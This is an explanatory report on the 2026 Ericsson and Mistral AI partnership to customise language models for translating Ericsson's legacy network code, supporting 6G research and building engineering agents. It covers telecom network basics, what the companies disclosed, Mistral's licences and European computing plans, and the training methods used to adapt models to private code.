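# The Ericsson and Mistral AI partnership on AI for telecom networks

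## The two companies, mobile networks and language models

On 19 February 2026 the Swedish network maker Ericsson and the French AI company Mistral AI announced that they would jointly research and develop AI tools for Ericsson's engineering work. Ericsson said the work would include translating legacy code, assisting 6G research, and building AI agents for complex workflows in its Networks organisation. Legacy code is old software still in use, often in a language or style that few engineers now know. 6G is the next generation of mobile technology. Standards bodies are still defining it, and Ericsson expects the first commercial 6G networks around 2030.

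### Ericsson

Ericsson began in 1876 as a Stockholm workshop that repaired telegraph instruments. It now sells mobile network equipment, software and services in more than 175 countries, mostly to operators of public networks but also to other businesses and public bodies. According to Ericsson's *Annual Report 2025*, sales that year were SEK 236.7 billion, of which services made up 39%, hardware 37% and software 23%. Ericsson has to maintain more code than the software share suggests, because its hardware also needs built-in software to work.

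Ericsson's largest business area, Networks, brought in SEK 151.0 billion, or 64% of sales. It makes the radio access network (RAN), which consists of the antennas, radios and computers that connect phones to an operator's core network. It also supplies the transport links between sites. Cloud Software and Services, which accounts for 26% of sales, makes the core network and the systems operators use to manage their networks and bill customers. The market research firm Dell'Oro put Ericsson's share of the RAN market outside China at about 37% in 2025. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in October 2025 that, by Dell'Oro's estimates, only Huawei was bigger worldwide.

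Research and development cost Ericsson SEK 48.9 billion in 2025, about a fifth of sales. That was down from SEK 53.5 billion in 2024, though restructuring charges, a write-down and currency movements explain nearly all of the fall. The company cut its headcount by 5,000 over the year, to about 89,000, and described the RAN market as flat. Sales rose 6% on the year in the third quarter of 2026, to SEK 59.5 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Ericsson returns to sales growth in Q3 with revenues up 6%*. Spending this much on engineering in a market with so little growth gives Ericsson an obvious reason to want the work done faster. Ericsson writes that its internal use of AI has already "started to generate sustainable productivity gains", but gives no figure.

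### From the handset to the core network

A modern 4G or 5G network carries a phone call as a stream of data packets, each holding about 20 milliseconds of speech, so the call takes much the same route as a web page or a text message.

The phone turns the bits of each packet into a radio signal and transmits it at a time and frequency assigned by the network. An antenna on a mast or rooftop picks up this signal along with those from many other phones. The radio, a unit mounted beside the antenna or built into it, amplifies the signals and converts them into a stream of numbers. An optical fibre carries that stream to the baseband computer, which may be at the foot of the mast or some kilometres away.

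Most of the hard computation happens in the baseband. Its software separates one phone's signal from another's, corrects transmission errors, removes the encryption that protects the radio link and puts the packets back together. It also contains the scheduler, the program that divides the radio channel among the phones in the cell. The antenna, radio and baseband make up the RAN, which Ericsson's Networks business builds.

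The packet travels from the baseband across the operator's transport network to the core network, a set of programs that run in data centres. The core checks the identity stored on the SIM card, keeps track of where each phone is, applies the terms of the subscription and counts usage. It then forwards the packet to the internet or, for a call to another mobile phone, towards the RAN at the other end, where the same steps run in reverse.

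The management systems sit outside this path. They collect measurements from thousands of cells and adjust settings such as transmission power or antenna beam direction. An rApp is a management application that helps to optimise a radio access network outside its real-time control, typically over periods of a second or longer.

### Why network software is hard to change

The baseband has the tightest deadlines. 5G divides time into slots, which last half a millisecond in the configuration that most mid-band networks use. For every slot, 2,000 times a second, the scheduler must decide which phones will send or receive, on which frequencies and at what data rate. A decision that arrives after its slot has begun is useless. This matters for code translation because a translated function can return the same values as the original and still bring down a cell by taking a fraction of a millisecond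 longer. Engineers therefore have to measure its running time on the target hardware as well as compare its outputs.

Programmers working to deadlines like these tend to write code for one particular chip. Ericsson designs its own processors for mobile networks, and software optimized for one of them relies on its instructions, its memory layout and the number of operations it can carry out at once. Little of that optimization carries over to a different chip. Ericsson has been working to make its software less dependent on particular chips. It describes its current RAN software as independent of the hardware and able to run on Ericsson's own chips as well as on other companies' central and graphics processors, and it has integrated that software with radios from more than ten other makers. This gives customers a choice, but engineers have to make the same functions meet the same deadlines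 on more platforms.

Network equipment also stays in use for decades. One of Ericsson's 500-series telephone switches, an electromechanical model from the 1920s, served Stockholm for 62 years, until 1985. Software arrived with AXE, the digital switching system that Ericsson began developing in the 1970s and later used as the basis for its first cellular networks. Ericsson's engineers programmed AXE in PLEX, a language the company had created for the system and that few outsiders had reason to learn. AXE's software became legacy code in a typical way. PLEX made sense when Ericsson chose it, but the system outlasted the supply of people who could program in it.

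New generations of mobile technology also run alongside older ones rather than simply replacing them. About 370 operators had launched commercial 5G by the end of 2025, but only around 90 had launched 5G standalone, which connects 5G radios to a 5G core. The rest connect 5G radios to a 4G core, so the older software has to keep running and work correctly with the new.

Operators also expect their networks to be carrier-grade, meaning very reliable. The term has no single official threshold, but a common yardstick is "five nines", or availability 99.999% of the time, which allows a little over five minutes of downtime a year, including planned maintenance. To come near that figure, suppliers duplicate critical hardware, write software that can restart one failed part while the others keep running, and install updates without dropping calls. Reliability matters because people make emergency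 calls over these networks, and Ericsson is selling more of them to police, rescue services and armed forces. The company supplies 206 live 5G networks in 85 countries, so a fault in software that many of them share can appear in many places at once.

### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. To produce an answer, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again, so a 500-token answer ordinarily takes 500 rounds. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts a very large body of existing text well. Source code is also text,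 so the same token-by-token procedure that continues an English paragraph can rewrite a function in another programming language. The procedure itself does not check that the new function compiles or does what the old one did.

A general model is a language model used as its maker released it, without further training on a company's private data. Its training data will have included a great deal of public code and many published telecom standards, but presumably not Ericsson's own source code. If an Ericsson engineer asks it what a function in the baseband software does, it will still produce a fluent answer, based partly on the function's name and partly on similar code elsewhere. The engineer cannot tell from the fluency whether the answer is right.

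One remedy is retrieval. A search program finds the function's source code, and perhaps the design document behind it, and adds both to the model's input along with the question, leaving the model's weights unchanged. If the search returns the wrong document, or an outdated version of the right one, the model will base its answer on that. The other remedy is a customised model, which has had further training on an organisation's private data or tasks. This training changes the weights, and so changes the model's predictions about, say, an in-house language or naming convention, even when the input contains no document on the subject. Further training costs more than retrieval, and what the model has learned goes out of date as the code base changes. Engineers can combine the two remedies.

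An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and acting on the results. To translate a module of code, an agent might search the code base for every place that uses the module, write a new version, compile it, correct any errors and run the tests, repeating the last few steps until the tests pass. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and nothing catches the mistakes, a 20-step task will succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). Compilers and tests catch many mistakes, which helps to explain why programming was among the first kinds of work where agents became useful. A workflow that ends in a judgement, such as which of several teams should handle a fault report, has fewer such checks.

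Agents are also slow compared with a network, since a single step takes seconds or more, thousands of times as long as a 5G slot. This does not limit the three lines of work, because Ericsson places the agents in its "data and engineering environments" and speaks of faster decisions in product development and deployment. Any error would reach an operator's network through the software and settings that engineers approve. Ericsson also builds AI into its products, including functions that let a network carry out most operational decisions with little human intervention, but that work began before the agreement with Mistral.

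### Mistral AI

Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, develops language models and is best known for releasing many of them with open weights. Anyone who downloads these weights can run the model on their own computers and, within the terms of the licence, train it further. Users of a closed model must send their questions to its maker's servers or to a cloud company that hosts it.

By late 2026 the company had built its whole offer around this difference. On Mistral's home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, "sovereign" means that the customer keeps control of the model, the data and the machines. Mistral supplies general models and specialist ones, including the Codestral family for programming. Customers can adapt the models to their own data with Forge, a platform it launched in March 2026, and can build and supervise agents with Studio. Mistral also offers Vibe, an assistant for research, coding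 and everyday tasks. It rents out computing capacity and will host models for customers who do not want to run them themselves. Ericsson's logo appears on the home page next to those of ASML, BMW, HSBC and other large companies.

Mistral's largest model is Mistral Large 4, introduced on 6 October 2026, more than seven months after the agreement with Ericsson. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres and says it used the same training environment that it offers customers through Forge. If so, a customer such as Ericsson gets tools that have already produced a very large model, though it would apply them to a far smaller and more specialised body of text.

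Mistral Large 4 is good at writing code, but it is not the best model available. Mistral and the data-labelling company Surge AI had professional annotators rate code from five models on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. A preview of Mistral Large 4 came second with 3.74, behind Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5 at 4.22 and ahead of three Chinese open-weight models at between 3.40 and 3.60. Its results on automated tests depend heavily on the task. It scored 61.7% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets agents difficult jobs on a computer's command line. Mistral published all of these figures itself and had an incentive to choose rivals that made its model look good, so the most believable result is probably its second place behind a closed model. A company that wanted only the strongest general model for writing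 code would have chosen a different one, but Mistral can offer weights that Ericsson's engineers can train on private source code and run on machines under their own control.

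## What the companies have disclosed about the agreement

Ericsson and Mistral have published very little about their agreement. They issued a press release in February 2026. Mistral then named Ericsson when it launched Forge in March and published a short customer page in May. The most specific account comes from Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, who described the code translation work to the technology news site VentureBeat in March. Neither company appears to have published a measured result since.

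### The February release

In the release of 19 February, Ericsson said that Mistral contributes its "model customization capabilities" and Ericsson contributes its research and its knowledge of networks. Ericsson also acts as "a design partner for the platform", though the companies did not say which platform. A design partner is usually an early customer that tries an unfinished product on its own problems and tells the maker what to change. In return it tends to get early access, more attention from the maker's engineers and sometimes a lower price. Ericsson probably gets help with its code, and Mistral probably learns what a large engineering company needs from a product it can sell to others.

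The companies described each of the three uses (code translation, 6G research and agents for the Networks organisation) in no more than a phrase. Their spokespeople added little detail and described the deal quite differently. Dag Lindbo, who heads AI and emerging technologies in Ericsson's Networks business, said AI for networks was about "precision, not hype". He mentioned the same three uses and said they would improve "time to value for customers", meaning how soon an operator benefits from what it buys. Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, said the partnership was about "transforming networks from the ground up".

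The list of uses doesn't support a claim that large. Faster code migration changes how Ericsson produces network software, but an operator might notice only that new features arrive sooner. Janiewicz said "we're customizing models", in the present tense, which suggests that the training work had already begun in February. The companies also promised "measurable outcomes for customers", but they named no measure, starting point or date for checking them.

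As far as outsiders can tell, the project will build tools for Ericsson's engineers. Ericsson describes the agents as being in its own Networks organisation, and operators do not hold the source code that Ericsson wants to translate. Some press coverage was less clear about who will use the results. In *Ericsson targets telco automation with Mistral AI tie-up*, Le Maistre wrote for the trade outlet TelecomTV that the partners would develop agents to help operators with the three uses.

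### Forge and the customer page of May

Mistral launched Forge less than four weeks after the February release. VentureBeat reported a Monday launch, which would be 16 March, while the startup news site 150sec gave 17 March. In its launch post, Mistral listed Ericsson as one of six organisations it had already worked with to train models on private data. The others were the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, the European Space Agency, the Italian consulting company Reply and two Singaporean government bodies, DSO National Laboratories and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency.

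The platform mentioned but not named in February was very probably Forge, although neither company has said so. Salamanca told VentureBeat that Mistral had been building Forge "behind the scenes" before the launch, which is when a design partner is useful. BusinessGhana's *Mistral bets on build your own AI as it takes on OpenAI*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, listed Ericsson among the partners to which Mistral had already made Forge available. On 21 May, Mistral (2026) published a customer page that repeats much of the February text but replaces "model customization capabilities" with "model customization platform". The main alternative is that "the platform" meant Mistral's products as a whole, including Studio, its tool for agents. Ericsson wants agents as well as customised models, so it may well use both Forge and Studio.

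In the few sentences on its customer page, Mistral wrote that "initial work" was aimed at uses such as code translation and AI-assisted 6G research. It did not mention the agents. Mistral may have shortened the list, or the agents may come later. That order would be sensible, since an agent that works with Ericsson's code needs a model that can read it.

In October 2026, Mistral's product page for Forge, *Build AI models that know your enterprise*, still showed Ericsson's logo. By then Mistral was offering customers in general "code modernization", which involves training a model on a company's private code so that it can restructure old systems and move them to new frameworks. If Forge was the February platform, Ericsson helped shape a product that its competitors can also buy. Any advantage Ericsson keeps over them has to come from its own code and data, and from the models it trained on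 that material.

### Codestral and Ericsson's in-house language

Salamanca's interview with VentureBeat contains the only technical detail on record. She said that Mistral had worked with Ericsson to customise Codestral to translate legacy code into modern code. The legacy code is in an internal Ericsson language that, according to VentureBeat, no off-the-shelf model has been trained on, which is the strongest reason given for customising one.

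VentureBeat calls the language an "internal calling language", probably a mishearing of "coding language", and writes that Ericsson has built up "half a decade" of knowledge around it. Five years is a very short history for legacy code. PLEX, the in-house language of Ericsson's AXE switches, is about half a century old and would fit the rest of the description well. But neither company has named the language, and Ericsson may have other, newer private languages.

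Salamanca said the manual migration took a year and each engineer needed six months of onboarding before being useful. She said customisation made the process "more scalable and faster", but gave no figure for the new process. She also did not say how much code was migrated in that year, how many engineers worked on it or whether the year included onboarding.

Still, a model might save a lot of time by shortening the six months of onboarding, even if it translated no faster than a trained person. If the onboarding is part of the year, a newly assigned engineer spends half the project learning to read the old code. But someone has to decide whether each translation is right. If Ericsson has engineers compare the old and new code line by line, those engineers need the same six months of training. Parity tests, which check that old and new code give the same outputs for the same inputs, would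 reduce that need, but people who understand the old system have to decide which inputs to test.

Salamanca did not say which version of Codestral Mistral had used. The most recent was 25.08, released at the end of July 2025. Mistral's documentation page, *Codestral* (2025), describes it as a model for code completion, which means producing short pieces of code quickly and often, for instance to fill a gap in the middle of a file. It can take in 128,000 tokens at a time. Translating a whole module into another language is a different task, so if Mistral started from this version, it presumably had to train the model on the task as well as the language.

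### What the companies have not disclosed

The following information is missing from the public record:

- what Ericsson pays, or whether it pays the normal price as a design partner
- how long the agreement lasts
- whether either company may do the same work with a competitor of the other
- who owns the trained models, and who may use them after the agreement ends
- which language the old code is in, and which language Ericsson is moving it to
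- how much code Ericsson wants to migrate, and how much it has migrated
- how often the translated code compiles, passes its tests or needs correction by an engineer
- whether the training ran on Ericsson's machines or on Mistral's

Companies seldom publish the commercial terms of such contracts, so their absence doesn't indicate how the work is going. The lack of published success rates makes the project harder to judge. A model might translate 9,000 of 10,000 functions correctly. If tests reliably identify the 1,000 failures, engineers can concentrate on those and save most of the effort, but if the tests miss many of them, engineers have to review all 10,000. The same accuracy could therefore save Ericsson years of work or hardly any, so a published success rate would mean little without an account of how Ericsson checks the code.

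The silence may simply be because Ericsson does not want competitors to know which of its systems are old. Mistral does publish some details of such work when a customer allows it. Its *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026) gives the languages and number of lines for a Fortran migration at an unnamed European energy operator.

### How Mistral sells Forge

The companies have not disclosed the price of Ericsson's agreement, but Salamanca told VentureBeat how Mistral generally charges for Forge. Customers pay a licence fee for the platform. For an additional fee, Mistral helps them collect and clean training data and generate artificial examples where real ones are scarce. It also hires out "forward-deployed scientists", AI researchers who join the customer's team for the project. Training can run on Mistral's machines or the customer's, and Mistral does not charge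 for computing when the customer supplies it.

Mistral sells its researchers' help along with the software because few companies employ anyone who has trained a large language model. According to the argument reported by BusinessGhana, companies usually lack the expertise to build good tests for a model and to judge whether they have enough data. Forge also contains the training methods that Mistral uses for its own flagship models, including reinforcement learning and further pretraining on a company's text. Salamanca said the simpler fine-tuning service that Mistral used to offer got customers only to a "proof-of-concept state", but she was promoting the new product and gave no measurements comparing the two.

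Computing is probably a small part of what Ericsson spends on the translation itself. Mistral's list price for Codestral is $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens. At roughly ten tokens a line, the standard model could read a million lines of code and write a million new ones for about $12. A hundred attempts at every line would cost $1,200. A customised model on private machines has different costs, but they would have to be far higher to approach the salaries of the engineers who prepare the training data and check the results.

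The option to train on its own machines is the most attractive part of the offer for a company with secrets like Ericsson's. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell tools for customising models, but Salamanca said that these run only in the sellers' clouds. When customers run Forge on their own computers, she said, Mistral can't see their data ("we don't see anything of it"). That is credible of the software, but less clearly true when the customer also hires Mistral's scientists, who can hardly help prepare the training data without seeing some of it. In that case the customer relies on a confidentiality agreement, as it would with any outside consultant.

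At its launch in March, Forge worked only with Mistral's own models, although Salamanca said that support for other open models would follow.

### Is Ericsson becoming a "sovereign supplier"?

Le Maistre called the agreement a step towards Ericsson becoming "a sovereign supplier of telco-specific AI capabilities" for European operators, though the companies did not use the word "sovereign" in their release. The trade site TeckNexus similarly presented the deal as a way for operators to get AI that meets European expectations on data and security without handing control to the hyperscalers, the very large and mostly American cloud companies.

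The description fits Ericsson better as a user of AI than as a supplier. All three disclosed uses are for its own engineers. An operator that buys a base station from Ericsson may get software written partly with a French model, but it gets no control over that model and no model of its own. This would change if Ericsson built Mistral's models into the products it sells, but neither company has announced a plan to do so.

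Ericsson's independence depends on who can see its data, who could stop its models from running, and who could prevent it from getting better ones.

#### Data and weights

The strongest argument for the deal is that Ericsson can keep its source code in-house if it trains and runs its models on its own machines. Most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, according to its August 2026 post *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. Customers who prefer Mistral's servers can choose to have their requests processed in Europe or the United States, but Mistral allows limited transfers of data to subcontractors outside the chosen region. A company that wants to be certain its data stays in that region still has to run the model itself.

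Holding the weights also protects Ericsson, because a file on its own disks keeps working if Mistral raises its prices, goes out of business or passes into foreign ownership. A customer that reaches a model over the internet has no such protection. Ericsson supports some of its equipment for decades, while models do not last long. Mistral (2025) released Large 3 in December of that year and deprecated it on 31 October 2026, directing users to Large 4.

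A company that holds a model's weights also decides when the model changes. Salamanca told VentureBeat about companies whose products had crashed because the maker of a closed model released a new version that gave longer answers. During a years-long migration, an unannounced model change could force Ericsson to repeat its checks.

#### Licences

The argument from downloadable weights is weaker when it comes to licensing, because having a model's file does not give a company the right to use it. Mistral releases its models under several licences. Large 3 is under Apache 2.0, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*, so anyone may use and modify it commercially, indefinitely. Large 4 has Mistral's own licence. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, describes it as free until the user starts selling access to the hosted model, and found it more generous than many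 people had feared. Ericsson could use Large 4 internally on those terms. If it wanted to run the model for operators as a paid service, it would have to check whether that counted as selling access.

Mistral customised its Codestral model for Ericsson. In October 2025 Mistral's *Model weights* listed Codestral under a non-production licence, and Mistral asked companies that wanted to use it commercially to get in touch. Another Mistral licence, the *Modified MIT License* (2025), bars companies with monthly revenue above $20 million from using a model, or modified versions of it, without a separate commercial licence. Ericsson's revenue is around $2 billion a month. For models like these, "open weights" gives a company of Ericsson's size little beyond the chance to examine them before buying a licence. What Ericsson may do with its customised Codestral depends on a contract that the two companies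 have not made public.

Mistral's standard contracts give an idea of what such a contract might contain. Under Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which apply to sales through cloud companies and resellers, customers keep the rights to their training data and to what they develop when customising a model, while Mistral keeps the rights to the underlying model. When the contract ends, the customer must stop using both the original and customised models, destroy every copy within seven days and certify that it has done so. Mistral may also discontinue a product with six months' notice.

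These are almost certainly not Ericsson's terms, since Ericsson deals with Mistral directly and is large enough to negotiate. But they show that a customer can own its customisation and still lose the customised model. If Ericsson had signed them, it would keep its training examples and tests when the agreement ended, but it would not have a working translator. A perpetual licence would prevent this. The companies have not disclosed whether Ericsson has one, and this is perhaps the most important of the undisclosed terms.

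Mistral also keeps some control over models that customers run on private machines. Under its separate terms for these customers (Mistral, 2026), they must send quarterly reports if their subscription has a usage limit, and must tell Mistral at once if they suspect that the weights have leaked. Mistral may audit them once a year, with ten business days' notice and access to their premises and computers, and may order them to destroy unauthorised copies. Mistral's *Additional Terms* (2025) also allow it to withdraw a model in the European Union's "systemic risk" category if it judges that the risk has become unacceptable. The category is meant for the most capable general-purpose models, so this clause is unlikely to affect a specialised code translator, but it could matter if Ericsson later built on something as large as Large 4 under a commercial contract.

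#### Chips and computing capacity

Mistral has gone further than most European AI companies in reducing its dependence on American clouds. It trained Large 4 in its own European data centres. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the training took about two months. Mistral also promised a European service for the model that it would run entirely itself, under European law and without relying on other digital service providers.

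In May 2026, Mistral's post *AI Now Summit 2026* announced a 10-megawatt data centre at Les Ulis, near Paris, for running models rather than training them, with the opening scheduled for the third quarter of the year. TeckNexus reported a planned investment of €1.2 billion in a data centre in Sweden, Ericsson's home country. According to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI's Big Spring*, Mistral has raised $830 million in debt to build its own sites. In August, the company set a goal of building up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030, a hundred times the capacity of Les Ulis.

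Mistral hopes to reach its 2030 capacity goal by signing up large companies in advance. These customers commit to buying capacity for several years, in what Mistral calls European Compute Units, and their commitments support the construction of the data centres. The goal therefore depends on how many customers sign. Ericsson's code translation needs only a tiny fraction of this capacity. The plans matter to Ericsson mainly because Mistral needs the computing power to train competitive models in the future.

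The processors come from Nvidia, an American company whose exports of advanced chips are subject to US government controls. Cornelißen noted that Mistral had published a compressed version of Large 4 in a format made for Nvidia's latest generation of chips. That version stores each parameter in four bits, so a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, more than a single graphics processor can hold. Owen (2026), in *What Mistral Large 4's open weights mean for coders*, called the model a data-centre workload. VentureBeat reported that Mistral and Nvidia are also developing an open model together and training it on Nvidia's cloud.

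No European company sells a processor comparable to Nvidia's, so for now every European AI supplier depends on Nvidia or one of its foreign competitors. If the United States restricted processor exports to Europe, the installed processors would keep working, and Ericsson could keep translating code. But Mistral would find it hard to train its next large model, and Ericsson would gradually be affected as the models it uses fell behind.

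Ericsson also has American partners. According to RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson* (2026), a sponsored article, it works with IBM on the software that operators use to manage their networks and bill customers. Ericsson supplies the systems and IBM supplies the IT services around them. This partnership concerns a different part of Ericsson's business from the Mistral deal, but it means that buying from Ericsson would not be enough for a European operator to avoid American suppliers.

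#### The gap in quality

The remaining drawback of choosing a European supplier is that Mistral's models trail the best closed ones. Comparisons with other open-weight models are more mixed. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines several programming tests in its Coding Agent Index. Mistral reported that the preview of Large 4 scored 49.8% on this index, ahead of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max. Mistral then trained the model for three more weeks before releasing the weights. According to Owen, Mistral said the finished version scored 48%, level with China's GLM-5.3, and used 47% fewer tokens per task.

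Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, while Cornelißen concluded that it still trailed the best open models from China. The two assessments differ partly because Mistral's covers only coding. For Ericsson's purposes, French and Chinese open models are close enough that it can choose between them on other grounds. Mistral now hosts a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, alongside its own. Because the weights are open and the model runs on Mistral's servers, customers can use it without sending data to China. By offering it, Mistral has accepted that its own models will not suit every customer.

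In security work, control over a model can matter more than its general ability. One test in the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index requires a model to reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then repair it. Mistral reported that Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. They refuse such tasks because attackers can use the same skill. But a network maker has good reasons to look for flaws in its own code, and for that it is better off with a weaker model that will do the task.

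The gap may also matter less for code translation than the rankings suggest, because no general model has been trained on Ericsson's private language. The strongest models may still be better at working out its rules from a manual and a few examples in their input. Neither company has published a comparison showing whether that ability outweighs training on thousands of private examples.

The companies have disclosed nothing that prevents Ericsson from using American models for other work. Ericsson can also move its translation project to a newer Mistral model, although it would have to repeat the training. Mistral plans to base a new generation of specialised models on Large 4, and these may well include a successor to Codestral. In that case, Ericsson's most durable assets would be its training examples and tests, which it can reuse with any model it is able to train.

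## How a language model is adapted to a company's private code

A general model working with a private language or library usually fills gaps in its training with code that resembles public code. Ericsson's researchers encountered this problem with older Mistral models before the partnership. In *Test code generation at Ericsson using Program Analysis Augmented Fine Tuned LLMs*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2025) used Mixtral models to write Java tests for Ericsson software. When given only a description of the test, the models called functions that did not exist, such as `add` where the real function might be named `append`. The models were already proficient in Java, so these errors concerned only Ericsson's private library.

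Models also get the syntax wrong in unfamiliar languages. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) tested open-weight models on Form, a language that particle physicists use to manipulate very long formulas. On 100 open-ended tasks, models with up to 756 billion parameters wrote no program that ran unless their input included documentation.

Language models find it much easier to read an unfamiliar programming language than to write it. The bank Morgan Stanley and the AI company Prime Intellect tested models on Q, a terse language used in finance, in their *Technical Report* (2025). One 14-billion-parameter model solved 0.7% of the problems in Q, but correctly translated 85.3% of the Q programs into Python. Ericsson is also translating from an obscure language into a modern one. But the Q programs were short and were originally written in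 Python, so old telecom code will be harder to read.

The following two lines are in an imaginary language, not Ericsson's:

```
TAKE CH FROM IDLE ELSE BUSY;
HOLD CH 30;
```

Suppose that `TAKE` removes the first free radio channel from the list `IDLE`, or jumps to the routine `BUSY` if the list is empty. `HOLD` then reserves the channel for 30 ticks of 10 milliseconds each. A correct translation into C++ would be:

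```
if (idle.empty()) return busy();
auto ch = idle.front();
idle.pop_front();
hold(ch, 300ms);
```

A general model could make mistakes that the compiler would accept. It could easily leave out the third line, so that the channel stays on the list and the next caller gets the same one. It could also write `30s` instead of `300ms`, which would reserve the channel for 100 times as long as intended.

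Forge offers several kinds of training to prevent such errors. Mistral groups them into pre-training, post-training and reinforcement learning, and VentureBeat lists the post-training methods as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and ODPO. Neither Ericsson nor Mistral has said which of these Mistral used for Ericsson's Codestral. The fullest public account of similar work comes from HTX, the Singaporean public safety agency that Mistral also named at Forge's launch. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (Ray et al., 2026) describes how HTX and Mistral adapted a 123-billion-parameter model to Singapore's languages, laws and institutions.

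### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining extends the model's original training to new text, such as source files, manuals and design documents. Nobody has to label this text. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the average next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of the text, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The logarithm is natural. If the model gives `ELSE` a probability of 1% after `TAKE CH FROM IDLE`, that token adds 4.6 to the sum, compared with 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

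After training on enough old code, the model will predict `ELSE` and the name of a routine after `TAKE`. It may also learn that programs never remove a channel from `IDLE` after taking it, which suggests that `TAKE` already removes it. But these two lines don't give the length of a tick, so the model can learn it only if the training text includes a manual, a comment or other code that does.

Records of how engineers changed the code are useful for the same reason. In *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's Gemini to the company's internal code with about a trillion tokens of such material. One dataset pairs a reviewer's comment with the code before and after the programmer addressed it. Another uses editor snapshots to find the changes that fixed a failed build. When training on edits, the researchers counted the loss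 only on the changed tokens, so the model learned to make the change rather than reproduce the file around it.

HTX and Mistral also used a trillion tokens for this stage. An in-house language cannot provide nearly as much text. At ten tokens a line, ten million lines of old code come to 100 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of what HTX and Mistral used. The Q project had only about 1.6 million tokens, from public repositories and documentation. Its two largest models soon began to overfit: they kept improving on the training text while getting worse on text held back for checking. The researchers therefore stopped training early. The amount of text available in Ericsson's old language probably falls somewhere between these cases, and its engineers would also have to watch for overfitting.

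### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of the task itself. For Ericsson, each example would be a piece of old code and its correct C++ translation, like the pair above. The loss is the same as before, but the training program usually computes it only on the tokens of the translation. The model therefore learns to respond to old code by writing C++ instead of continuing it.

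The examples have to vary. If every `HOLD` in the training pairs has the value 30, the model can reach a low loss by always writing `300ms`. When the pairs include values of 5, 80 and 200 ticks, the simplest rule that fits them is to multiply by ten.

The best source of pairs is code that Ericsson's engineers have already migrated by hand. If there is too little of it, a model can generate more, as long as the errors are filtered out. Chargeishvili had a large model write about 10,000 Form programs to match written instructions, then ran each one and discarded those that failed or gave trivial results. A second model checked whether the remaining programs followed the instructions. After duplicates were removed, 2,465 examples remained. Without such checks, generated examples may contain invented functions and do more harm than good, according to *To See is Not to Master* (2026), a study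 of private code libraries.

Fine-tuning also teaches the style of the examples. Morgan Stanley and Prime Intellect built their Q examples from Python solutions to programming puzzles, and their models began to write Q that looked like Python. The researchers had the impression that the models often answered general questions about Q better before fine-tuning. If Ericsson's pairs translate old code line by line, the customised model will probably do the same, and could produce correct C++ that keeps every jump of the original and is nearly as hard to maintain.

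### Preference training

Engineers may prefer one correct translation to another because it is easier to read or follows the team's naming conventions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such choices. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* credits the method to Rafailov and colleagues. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the loss is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

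- $x$ is the prompt, here the old code.
- $y_w$ is the preferred translation and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before this stage.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. With a larger $\beta$ the loss levels off after a smaller change.
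- $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, by the formula $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Suppose engineers prefer the C++ translation above to an equivalent one that calls the channel `tmp1`. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the term in square brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred version and halves the probability of the other, the term in brackets rises to 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

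Mistral's technical paper *Ministral 3* (2026) explains ODPO, or online direct preference optimization, which the VentureBeat article does not. Ordinary DPO uses pairs of answers collected before training, and as the model changes, these may no longer resemble what it writes. In ODPO, the current model writes two new answers to each prompt. A separate reward model, trained on earlier preferences, then estimates the probability $p$ that the first answer is better.

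Mistral puts this probability directly into the loss instead of declaring a winner. If $m$ is the square bracket in the DPO formula, with the first answer in the place of $y_w$, the loss becomes:

$$L = -p\log\sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

If the reward model gives the first answer a 55% chance of being better, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m)$ is also 0.55, so the model learns only a slight preference. HTX and Mistral also used this method, partly to stop the model from producing answers that never end. Such answers would be a problem in a code translator too.

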